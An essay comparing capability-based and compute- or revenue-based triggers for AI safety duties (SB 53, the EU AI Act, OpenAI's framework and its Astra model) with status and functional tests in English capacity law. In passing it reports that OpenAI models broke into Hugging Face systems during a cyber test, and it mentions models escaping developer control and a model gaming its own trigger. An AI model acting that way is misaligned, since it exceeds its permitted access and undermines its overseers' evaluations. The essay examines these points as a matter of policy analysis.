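# Functional and categorical tests for triggering obligations at AI capability thresholds

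## What a trigger does and how the two kinds differ

Some laws and company safety policies impose extra duties on an AI developer once a model meets a stated condition, called a trigger. Rule-makers write triggers in two different ways. California's SB 53, a 2025 law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers a model if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, regardless of what the model can do. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), instead defines its top cybersecurity level by what a model can do, however much computing went into training it. One way for a model to reach that level is to find unknown software flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

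The California line is a categorical trigger, which a model meets by having a fixed attribute, regardless of what the model can do. The attribute can also belong to the company, as with annual revenue. OpenAI's line is a functional trigger, which a model meets when its developer shows that it has a specific ability or cannot rule this out. Lawyers have argued for decades over the same choice in capacity law, which decides when a person may make a legally valid decision. The law can draw its line at a class of people, such as everyone under 18, or it can test whether a particular person is able to make a particular decision.

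### What follows a trigger, and why rules have one

Some duties are much heavier than others. At the light end, SB 53 requires the developer of a covered model to publish a short transparency report at release and to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the developer must then assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's policy goes further. Its "High" level requires security controls during development and safeguards before release. At "Critical", the level that involves unknown software flaws, the company commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

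On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in an upcoming model, Astra. It tightened security and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records. It planned to give a small group of testers the most advanced cyber functions first.

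The halt was only partial, since some training continued under stricter controls. The trigger's own effect is also hard to isolate, because a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, fell in the same period. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links that pause both to concern about Astra and to an incident in which other OpenAI models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test.

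The main reason to use a trigger, rather than give everybody the same duties, is that the heavier duties are expensive. OpenAI said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Requiring such monitoring for a university's small language model would add very little safety. The California legislature gave a similar reason in its findings, saying it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

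The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, argues in its *Issue Brief* that developers should set thresholds in advance. Safeguards against biological or cyber misuse can take a long time to build, and without a predefined threshold, the decision about when to build them risks becoming ad hoc. One could add that a developer who decides only after seeing the test results, with a launch date already set, has a motive to find the results acceptable.

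### Measuring compute and measuring ability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A developer with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, to reach 10^26 operations. Developers can calculate this before training starts, so SB 53 applies to a developer who has begun a training run and *intends* to use that much compute.

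Lawmakers choose what counts toward the total. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning. It leaves out inference, the computing a model uses each time it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing regimes and found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference. This omission matters more now that developers can get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer. Two models with identical training compute may therefore perform quite differently in use.

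A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and a capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that the testers are looking for. OpenAI uses two forms of evaluation. Automated tests have a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. "Deep dives" then check what the automated tests seem to show, for example by having human experts work on the problem alongside the model or by running a laboratory study. A group of OpenAI leaders weighs all the evidence and recommends a finding, which neither form of evaluation determines automatically.

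Test scores also depend on elicitation, the effort (prompting, tools, fine-tuning) that goes into bringing out a model's full ability. A model that has learned to refuse hacking requests may fail a hacking test even though it has the relevant skills. Under OpenAI's policy, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, run it at its strongest settings, and give it the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). If outsiders will be able to download the model, testers should also consider fine-tuning it, since an attacker could do the same. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may find a better technique later.

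A model that breaks into a hardened system under test conditions has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have it in a form the testers didn't manage to bring out. A functional trigger therefore usually has to cover cases where the developer cannot rule out the ability, as well as cases where somebody has demonstrated it. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy SB 53 and the EU rules, OpenAI reports having treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they were. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. With Astra, the ability could not be ruled out at first, and the positive finding came 25 days later.

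Triggers of both kinds can fail in two ways. In a missed crossing (a false negative), the model has the dangerous ability but the trigger does not fire. In a needless trigger (a false positive), the trigger fires although the model lacks the ability. Suppose a line at 10^26 FLOP is meant to catch models that can build attacks on unknown software flaws. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that can build such attacks is a missed crossing, and a translation model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP that cannot is a needless trigger. Both errors occur even when the rule is applied correctly, because compute is an imperfect proxy for the ability. The Frontier Model Forum lists both as weaknesses of compute lines. In capability tests, weak elicitation leads to missed crossings, and caution about an inconclusive result leads to needless triggers.

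Whether something counts as an error depends on which ability the rule is for, and a compute threshold is rarely for just one. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The same model could trigger the rule needlessly with respect to weapons and correctly with respect to cyberattacks. How much an error matters also depends on the duty involved. Under SB 53, a needless trigger requires little more of a developer with modest revenue than a web page and a reporting procedure, whereas a needless Critical rating could mean losing weeks of training.

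### Two questions inside the word "functional"

A compute threshold and a test for hacking ability differ in two respects, and calling one of them "functional" conflates those two differences.

A rule can measure either the ability itself or a proxy, which is something easy to measure that stands in for it. Once a model crosses the line, the duties can cover either one danger only or the model as a whole. These two choices can vary independently, which gives four kinds of trigger.

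| | Duties for the model as a whole | Duties for one danger |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule measures a proxy** | A line on training compute | A duty based on training data from one field, such as biology |
| **The rule measures ability** | A composite benchmark index | A cyber or biology capability threshold |

Most existing rules take one of two opposite forms. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted capability thresholds in their safety policies, while regulators in the EU and the US have used training compute.

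The other two corners are less familiar. One is a composite benchmark index, which combines scores from many tests into one number for general ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses something close to this. It defines the AI that outside auditors should examine as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks. This definition is based on what systems can do, but a high score would not identify any particular danger.

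The nearest real example of a data-based trigger tied to a single danger is probably US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025. The order set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It fits only half of the description, because the lower threshold was aimed at one danger but triggered the same reporting duty as the general one, which was not limited to that danger.

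Separating the two questions helps in assessing the complaint that compute thresholds miss small but dangerous models. If the small model is generally capable, switching to a composite index fixes the problem. If it is a narrow biology model, the switch may not help, because a system can have dangerous abilities in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks, as Brundage and colleagues point out. A trigger based on training data could catch that model without anyone testing its abilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest using several thresholds, one for general ability and others for specific risks, with any one of them sufficient to trigger obligations.

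Neither border in the table is sharp. The one between ability and proxy is blurred because a test of ability can itself be a proxy. OpenAI's policy describes automated evaluations as measuring "proxies" for a crossing. The Critical description covers exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, and no benchmark comes close to testing that. When OpenAI assessed Astra, the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from vulnerabilities that are already public. The company worried that the model had seen those vulnerabilities in training, so it built a private set of 20 more recent ones. Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found new flaws and chained them into working attacks. Only this last exercise closely resembles the ability in the description. The benchmark score is a proxy too, though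 a far closer one than a count of operations.

Heavy duties triggered by one danger affect the whole model. A developer can restrict who may use a model's hacking skills without affecting its other abilities, but halting a training run over cyber risk also stops whatever the model would have learned about medicine or mathematics.

A single model can face both categorical and functional triggers, and under SB 53 some do. The state sets the categorical trigger, a compute threshold that determines which models the law covers. A developer of such a model with more than $500 million in annual revenue must then publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its functional triggers, which are the capability thresholds it has chosen for identifying catastrophic risk.

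### The four positions

There are four positions on which triggers to use. The first relies on categorical triggers such as compute, revenue or company size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 white paper, takes this view and calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. The second tests for each dangerous ability separately, which is now the most common approach in company safety frameworks. The third is a mixed position in which crossing a compute threshold creates a presumption that the developer can rebut, and a regulator can designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold. The fourth replaces fixed thresholds with written arguments that each step is safe, or with measures of how fast AI is progressing. OpenAI moved some way towards this position in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured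 safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

Defenders of functional and categorical triggers disagree about how often each kind misclassifies a model, where to set the threshold when the measurement is uncertain, and how easily a developer or the model itself can game the trigger.

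## The debate in capacity law over status and decision-specific tests

Capacity law determines when a person's choice stands and when others may choose for him, for example when a man with dementia signs away his house or a prisoner refuses an operation. Lord Stephens (2021), giving the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *A Local Authority v JB*, sets out three tests. Under a status test, capacity depends on a class the person belongs to, such as an age group, a diagnosis or the residents of an institution. Under an outcome test, it depends on whether the decision itself seems reasonable. Under a functional test, it depends on whether this person can make this decision, which roughly means that he understands what he is choosing and what is likely to follow, and can communicate a choice.

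The English case *Re C*, reported in 1994, shows that the three tests can give different results. C was 68, had paranoid schizophrenia and was serving a prison sentence when gangrene developed in his foot. His surgeon expected him to die soon without an amputation below the knee. C said he would rather die with two feet than live with one. He also believed, falsely, that he was a doctor. Under a status test he would have lost the right to decide because of his diagnosis, and under an outcome test he would have lost it because he refused the operation. The judge asked instead whether C's illness had left him unable to understand the nature, purpose and effects of an amputation. He concluded that nobody had shown this and barred the hospital from operating without C's consent, as Ireland's Law Reform Commission recounts in a 2005 consultation paper.

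*Mental capacity* (2018), a review of the competing tests in a psychiatric journal, reports that C recovered on antibiotics. His recovery does not count in favour of the functional test, because on the judge's approach the decision was C's to make even if it had killed him.

### Why the Law Commission chose the functional test

The Law Commission, which proposes law reform for England and Wales, took up the subject in 1989. The immediate problem was that no person or court could take a medical decision for an adult who lacked capacity. A case that year, *Re F*, had drawn attention to this gap, according to the Commission's *Mental Incapacity* project page. The existing rules on money and property let a patient make either all such decisions or none, as Bartlett describes in *Re-thinking the Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2022). Until 1983, guardians appointed because of a person's mental disorder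 had the powers of a father over a fourteen-year-old, whether or not the disorder affected the person's ability to decide.

The Commission set out the possible approaches in a 1991 consultation paper, *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making*, and chose between them in its 1995 final report. It rejected the status test as "out of tune with the policy aim" of encouraging people to take whatever decisions they can. It rejected the outcome test because it "penalises individuality and demands conformity". English judges still rely on that second reason. In a case about refusing life-saving treatment, reported in 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, the court held that weighing the merits of the refusal would risk discriminating against the person who made it.

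The Commission also observed that most people who are not in a coma can make at least some decisions, and that their ability may change from week to week or even hour to hour. A status test can't account for such changes. It also works poorly when a person can make some decisions but not others at the same time. In *Park v Park*, which the Law Reform Commission cites, an elderly man married and signed a will on the same day. The court found that he had the capacity to marry but not to make the will. A test based only on his age or diagnosis would have given the same answer to both questions.

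Sometimes the class a person belongs to is a bad proxy for capacity. The same Irish paper describes *Clark v Clark*, a Canadian case about a 20-year-old with cerebral palsy who could not speak. He wanted to visit a group home, and his father, who feared he couldn't cope there, asked a court to declare him mentally incompetent. The son communicated through a system of symbols, and the judge was satisfied that he knew what he wanted. His physical disability was obvious and severe, but it had no bearing on whether he could decide.

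### Working through the 2005 Act

Parliament adopted most of the Commission's scheme in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales. The test is in its first three sections. For example, it might be applied to a widow of 82 with moderate dementia. She has to decide whether to stay at home with visiting carers or move to a care home near her daughter. She also owns four rented flats and a portfolio of shares that somebody has to manage. Her son thinks she can neither decide where to live nor manage the flats and shares.

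Section 1 presumes that the widow has capacity, so the son must rebut this on the balance of probabilities. Her age and condition cannot establish incapacity by themselves. He must also show that people have taken all practicable steps to help her decide, such as using simple language or pictures, or taking her to see the care home. Stephens explains that his challenge fails if he cannot show this. He also cannot win just by pointing out that she has fallen twice and that staying at home would be unwise.

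Section 3 then lists four abilities, and a person who lacks any one of them cannot make the decision. She must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it for at least a short time, use or weigh it in making the decision, and communicate the decision by some means. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test and expect the first three abilities to cover the vast majority of cases.

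Suppose the widow explains that she might fall at night with nobody there, that the care home has staff at all hours, and that she would rather keep her garden and take the risk. She remembers this throughout the conversation and gives the same answer at the end, so she can decide where to live. Then her accountant explains, with diagrams, that selling a flat would bring in cash but end the rent that pays for her carers. Each time the accountant returns to the rent, she believes the flats are already sold. She cannot retain the information long enough to use it, even after repeated attempts on different days.

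Section 2 also requires that she be unable to decide *because of* a mental impairment or disturbance, which may be temporary. Her dementia has damaged her memory, so the link is clear. If she could follow the accountant but refused to listen because she had always found money boring, she would not lack capacity under the Act. So she chooses her home, and someone else manages the flats in her best interests.

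Managing the flats involves dozens of decisions, however, and the widow may be able to make some of them, such as whether to repaint a hallway. A former head of the Court of Protection, which hears these cases, raised this difficulty about the Commission's proposals. In a comment that the Law Reform Commission quotes, he called the functional test ideal for one-off transactions like a will or a contract but doubted that it suited the continuing management of property. Someone has to choose how to group the decisions before anyone can test the person's capacity to make them.

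### How the description of the decision changes the answer

Two leading cases depended on that choice. In the first, a woman with a learning disability, PC, had married NC in 2006 while he was serving a 13-year sentence for serious sexual offences against his previous wives. PC believed that they had framed him. As his release approached, the local authority asked the Court of Protection to decide whether she had the capacity to live with him.

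The trial judge asked whether she could decide to resume married life with this particular man. He found that she could not understand or weigh the risk NC posed, though he presumed her capable on every other issue before him. Her lawyers argued that he should have asked the general question of whether she understood what living with a husband involves, and that NC's record would then not be part of the relevant information.

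The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in 2013 but still let her live with him. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *PC & NC v City of York Council* (2013), Lord Justice McFarlane held that removing the facts from some decisions leaves "nothing for the evaluation of capacity to bite upon". The information PC had to understand therefore included NC's convictions. But the trial judge had not explained why a woman who could make nearly every other decision, including the decision to marry, could not make this one. He had also found only that her inability "significantly relates to" her disability, a weaker link than the Act's "because of". McFarlane thought that judges who look for the impairment first tend to neglect the causal link, so a court should establish the inability before asking about its cause.

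So a narrow description brought in the most damaging information and also required the court to explain more. A reader who thinks PC was in danger may find the result alarming. All three appeal judges were aware of the danger, and Lord Justice Lewison ended by hoping everything would turn out well.

The outcome of JB's case depended on how each court described the decision he had to be able to make. JB was a 38-year-old autistic man who badly wanted a sexual partner. He understood the mechanics of sex, the risks of pregnancy and disease, and that he could say no. The trial judge asked whether he could *consent to* sexual relations and found that he could. The Court of Appeal, considering the same evidence, asked whether he could decide to *engage in* them, which also required him to understand that the other person must be able to consent and must keep consenting throughout. JB had told a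 psychologist that a woman who had said yes could not change her mind partway through. The court set aside the finding of capacity and made an interim declaration that there was reason to believe he lacked it.

In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld the new description. Nobody may consent to sex on another person's behalf, so a final finding of incapacity would rule out sexual relations for JB altogether. His counsel argued that the test set people like him up to fail, citing a manual for criminal judges that lists eight ways of proving absence of consent. Stephens answered that JB had to understand something that everyone who has sex must think about, but did not need to know the manual. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy, a legal commentary site, holding JB to this requirement is discriminatory unless it is something anyone should be able to understand. Testing JB could not show whether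 anyone should be able to understand it.

### The case for the status test

The law sets the voting age at 18, although people do not suddenly acquire political judgement at that age. It is hard to think of a better rule. Stephens gives the voting age as an example of where a "fairly arbitrary rule of thumb" is convenient, and *Mental capacity* says that status tests are useful where a whole population needs a quick and simple rule. Every citizen can check the voting age without a lawyer, and officials have no discretion in applying it.

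The lack of discretion matters more than the speed, I would say, if one looks at what the alternative has been.

Several Southern US states once required voters to pass a literacy test. This was nominally a functional test, but registrars used it to turn away Black citizens. An age limit gives a hostile official much less discretion.

Functional tests are also slow and intrusive. JB's assessment required psychologists to question him about sex over several sessions, and his answers are now in a public judgment. In *Nottinghamshire County Council v JW & Anor*, Judge Rogers (2026) found in March that a 57-year-old woman had capacity in all material areas. His judgment was the fourth full one in the proceedings, 15 months after the first, and he called this "a matter of profound regret". Some of that time went on disputed facts and an appeal about them. Still, the presumption of capacity was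 in her favour throughout.

The Law Reform Commission preferred the functional test but accepted that a person with a profound and lasting lack of capacity may not need a new assessment for every decision.

The voting age is an easy case for the status test, however, because a well-informed 17-year-old has to wait only a year, while a person with a lasting diagnosis may be wrongly classified by a status rule for life. This probably explains why modern law keeps status tests for some purposes and not others. The 2005 Act itself bars carers and others from using its powers over children under 16, and it requires a person to be 18 before granting a lasting power of attorney. *Mental capacity* argues that the impairment condition in section 2 is also a status test. A person with no impairment passes it, however poor their reasoning.

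### The disability committee's objection

That condition is one target of the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, which interprets the UN disability convention. In paragraph 15 the committee rejects all three tests, including the functional one. It argues that states apply the functional test in a discriminatory way to people with disabilities, and that the test rests on a presumption that the inner workings of the human mind can be assessed accurately, then denies a core human right to anyone who fails. The committee wants people to get support to make their own decisions instead of having others decide for them. It does not mention the 2005 Act by name, but 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Law Discussion Paper* (2014) concludes that the committee regards such arrangements as breaching the convention.

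One reply is that the convention does not require this. *Mental capacity* points out that the convention concerns legal capacity, meaning a person's standing as an agent in law, and does not directly criticise functional tests of mental ability. This is a fair reading of the convention, but it does not answer the committee's argument, which expressly criticises those tests.

Another reply is to accept the discrimination charge and repair the Act. In a 2014 position paper described in the same review, Martin and colleagues at the University of Essex argued that a compliant law would drop any diagnostic condition and presume that others should follow a person's wishes where they can find out what those wishes are. Without a diagnostic condition, the test would apply to everyone, so courts could overrule people with no disability, which many supporters of the present Act would dislike.

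Removing the condition does not answer the claim that nobody can see into a mind. Defenders can reply that courts infer mental states all the time. Jurors in a murder trial work out what the defendant intended from words and conduct, and JB's judges similarly relied on what he repeatedly told a psychologist. The inference is weaker for "use or weigh", because the assessor must judge how much weight a person gave a consideration. *Mental capacity* concedes that an assessor's own values can affect this judgement and calls it the Act's Achilles heel. Clinicians tend to accept the reasoning of a patient who agrees with them and question that of a patient who refuses, which in effect brings back the outcome test. The review still regards the functional test as the "least worst" option. That seems right if the law must sometimes override a choice, but the committee disputes that premise.

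### Whether riskier decisions need a stricter test

If a man with early dementia and acute appendicitis agrees to surgery, few doctors would examine his reasoning closely, but they would if he refused. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended this difference in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They argued that the level of ability a person needs should rise with the expected harm of acting on the choice, because anyone judging competence has to balance respecting the person's choice against protecting their welfare. *Mental capacity* recounts an earlier version of the idea in a 1977 paper by Roth, Meisel and Lidz, which proposed different tests for decisions with different balances of risk and benefit.

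Buchanan and Brock accepted the odd consequence that the man could be competent to consent to the operation but incompetent to refuse it. Critics, among them Mark Wicclair in *Patient Decision-Making Capacity and Risk* (1991), doubted this because accepting and refusing answer the same question and draw on the same information. They also suspected that a sliding standard lets doctors overrule any refusal they consider dangerous enough, which would reintroduce the outcome test.

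We could keep much of the intuition without the oddity by holding the required ability fixed and requiring more evidence of it, or more care in gathering that evidence, as the danger increases. An airline might reasonably check more carefully that a pilot can land when her plane is full, even though she doesn't need to be better at landing. On this view, the doctors are right to question the refusing patient for longer, but they shouldn't require greater ability from him.

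The 2005 Act is closer to this second view. Its official code of practice states that understanding the relevant information is "even more important" when a decision could have serious or grave consequences, and Stephens relied on that passage in JB's case. But he held that a single test applies to all decisions, and the standard of proof stays at the balance of probabilities. Serious consequences mainly add to what a person must understand. This has a limit, since he thought that requiring people with impairments to foresee more, or to analyse more finely, than everybody else would detract from their autonomy.

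### How far assessors agree

If two competent assessors examine the same person, they ought to reach the same answer. Researchers usually measure this with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each find capacity in 80% of patients. If they answered at random in those proportions, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree 84% of the time, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

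In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (1997), Marson, McInturff and colleagues showed five experienced physicians videotaped interviews with 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older people, and asked them to judge whether each person could consent to medical treatment. The physicians agreed 98% of the time about the healthy group but only 56% of the time about the patients (kappa 0.14). In a follow-up, *Consistency of Physicians' Legal Standard and Personal Judgments of Competency in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease* (2000), Marson, Earnst and colleagues had physicians apply specific legal standards, such as understanding the treatment or giving rational reasons, before making an overall judgement. Kappa for the overall judgement rose to 0.48.

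Physicians were not randomly assigned to a method, so the standards may not explain the whole improvement. Later work suggests that agreement can be higher. In *Reliability of Mental Capacity Assessments in Psychiatric In-patients*, Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005) had two interviewers assess the same patients on separate days using a structured interview, and found a kappa of 0.82. Agreement depends heavily on how many cases are close. Psychiatric wards include patients who clearly have or clearly lack capacity, whereas mild Alzheimer's disease puts many patients near the line.

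Assessors can also agree with each other and both be wrong. Some people with frontal lobe damage do well in interviews but fail in daily life, which clinicians call the "frontal lobe paradox". *Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three such patients who performed well on most standard tests. When asked to run simple errands on a shopping street, they worked inefficiently, broke the rules and left tasks undone. A patient like this may tell an assessor that he must pay the rent before spending on anything else, then spend all his wages on payday. Two assessors who rely on the interview will both record that he can manage his money. In 2018 NICE, England's health guidance body, therefore advised assessors to supplement interviews by observing how such people function in the real world.

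### What carries over to AI

The problem of description also arises for AI thresholds, in almost the same form. OpenAI's Critical level refers to finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. If "some" replaced "many", or "well-defended" were dropped, a weaker model would reach the level with the same test results. As with JB, more testing can't settle which wording is right. Marson's findings on physicians suggest that a vague description would also lead the people reading the results to disagree, especially about models close to the line, although doctors watching patients are only loosely comparable to engineers reading test logs.

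The duty to help a person before finding incapacity resembles elicitation, since both stop a tester from accepting a failure that better support would have prevented. But while the widow will usually try her best because she wants to keep control of her home, a developer avoids expensive duties if its model fails, so nobody can assume it will push for the model's best performance. A model that does well on benchmarks but poorly in a real network is similar to the frontal lobe paradox, though when the ability is dangerous, trusting the benchmarks triggers the duties needlessly.

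The Law Commission's reasons for rejecting status tests are much less useful for AI models, because they concerned autonomy and conformity rather than how often each test is wrong. Classing a person by diagnosis can be demeaning even when the classification is accurate. A company whose model is classed by training compute can object that the threshold is inaccurate or expensive, but it has no comparable complaint about being demeaned. Anyone who wants to extend the functional test from people to models therefore has to show that it works better for models, rather than rely on the conclusion reached in capacity law.

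The most important difference between capacity law and AI thresholds is that a finding of incapacity takes a right from a person, while a finding of dangerous capability puts a duty on a developer. If a court wrongly finds incapacity, the person loses control over part of their life. Wrongly finding capacity mostly exposes the person to their own bad decision, although JB's case shows that others can be at risk too. With AI, triggering obligations needlessly wastes a developer's money and time, while failing to notice that a model has crossed a threshold can injure people who had no say in the matter.

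This makes the presumption of capacity awkward to apply to AI models. Taken literally, it would presume that every model has the dangerous ability, so the duties would apply to all of them. But the presumption exists to protect people from restriction without proof, and following that purpose would mean that no duties applied to a model until a regulator proved it had the ability. Capacity law gives no reason to prefer either reading. The developer holds the model, the training records and most of the test results, which is a reason to make it bear at least some of the burden of proof. But it is hard to prove that an ability is absent, and a small company with a harmless model may not be able to afford to try.

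The standard of proof should probably differ as well. The balance of probabilities treats the two kinds of error as about equally bad, which is defensible when the same person bears most of the harm from both. OpenAI applied a much more cautious standard to Astra, tightening security because it could not rule out the Critical ability. A court that took away a person's right to make decisions because it could not rule out incapacity could do so to almost anyone with a diagnosis.

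## The case for categorical triggers based on compute, revenue or company size

Much of the case for compute thresholds is that a developer can work out a model's training compute while still planning it, whereas nobody can test the model for dangerous abilities until it exists.

A developer can estimate the training compute of a standard language model from the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model will learn from. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A developer planning a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens should expect about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it knows before renting any chips that SB 53 will apply.

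Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that developers already estimate how much compute a training run will need before it starts, because a large run can use tens of thousands of chips. Early notice matters most for security. Testing a model after training can't undo a theft that happened during training, but a developer who knows in advance that the duty will apply can secure the data centre before the run begins.

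Developers can test unfinished versions of a model, so the contrast with ability tests is a bit less sharp than this suggests. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra almost four weeks before releasing it, but training was already under way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, adds that developers can establish abilities reliably only after the fact, so they would struggle to predict whether a purely functional law would cover them.

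### Outside checks and small developers

Outsiders can also check compute without learning a developer's secrets. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so a developer billed for 100,000 chip-weeks can have run at most about 1.9 × 10^25 operations on those chips. The cloud company can calculate this without access to the model, data or code. Checking a claim about a model's abilities requires much deeper access, and two competent evaluators may choose different tests and disagree.

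Measuring training compute from bills works less well for a developer that owns its data centres, because no cloud provider bills it. The industry also has no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Still, a 20% error in counting operations matters only to developers very close to the threshold.

The third advantage is that large amounts of compute are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and those for 10^25 about $7 million. Almost no university lab will reach the higher figure, and most startups won't either.

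*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, defends compute thresholds in reply to Gavin Newsom, California's governor, who had asked whether the law should look at compute and cost or at "the system's actual risks". The article argues that finding out the actual risks requires tests, and somebody has to decide which models to test. If developers released 1,000 new models in a year and a serious evaluation cost $200,000, testing them all would cost $200 million, nearly all of it spent on models that nobody expected to be dangerous. If a compute threshold picked out 20 of them, testing would cost $4 million, and the companies paying for it could afford to.

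A regulator could also avoid testing every model in depth by using a cheap benchmark, instead of a compute threshold, to decide which ones need a full evaluation. The benchmark would measure ability more directly, but it wouldn't give the advance notice that a compute threshold does. A threshold based on the number of users would have the same drawback, because nobody can count users until after release.

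The voting age has much the same appeal, and people know years ahead when it will apply to them.

### Compute as a first filter

None of these defenders thinks compute measures danger. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy" for risk because three links connect the two: more compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk.

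Compute is linked to risk through loss and ability, and each imperfect link weakens the overall correlation. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.95 between compute and loss (ignoring the sign), 0.8 between loss and ability, and 0.6 between ability and risk. If the relationships are linear and compute affects risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.46, so compute accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in risk (0.46 squared).

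The second link can be weak because abilities sometimes appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and the scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but an attack also either works or fails. The third link depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets defend themselves.

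Heim and Koessler conclude that a rough measure should trigger only cheap and tentative duties, and that expensive ones should depend on a better measure. Under their scheme, a developer whose model passes the compute threshold must notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The results then determine which safeguards the model needs. They would let compute alone trigger a few precautions, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Similarly, assessors at the US Environmental Protection Agency first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

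Using a categorical trigger to decide which models to test deals with needless triggers much better than with dangerous models that the trigger misses. A needless trigger ends after some paperwork and a round of tests, but a dangerous model below the threshold is never tested, so no later step corrects the mistake.

### How the American state laws work

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Heim and Koessler would let a rough measure trigger most duties of this kind.

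Under SB 53 (reproduced in the policy database AGORA), a company above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates together also exceeded the revenue threshold in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has considerably more obligations.

| | Over 10^26 operations | Also over $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **Report at release** | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them |
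| **Critical safety incidents** | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| **Safety framework** | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| **Risks from using models in-house** | None | Send summaries of assessments to the state, normally every three months |
| **Staff who raise concerns** | No retaliation | Also an anonymous internal channel |
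| **Civil penalties for breaking the transparency rules** | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row is surprising. A startup with a model above the compute line has to report a critical safety incident, but the penalty section does not apply to it if it fails to do so. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue. The startup also does not have to publish anything about a frontier model it keeps in-house, because the transparency report is due only when it deploys the model.

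The legislature designed the revenue threshold to spare startups. An earlier analysis for the California State Assembly proposed $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final Act set the threshold at $500 million. Companies can easily tell whether they are above it, because the previous year's revenue determines their status for the whole year. The disadvantage is that the heavier duties reach fast-growing companies late. A company whose revenue jumps from $50 million to $2 billion during 2027 keeps the lighter duties until 2028.

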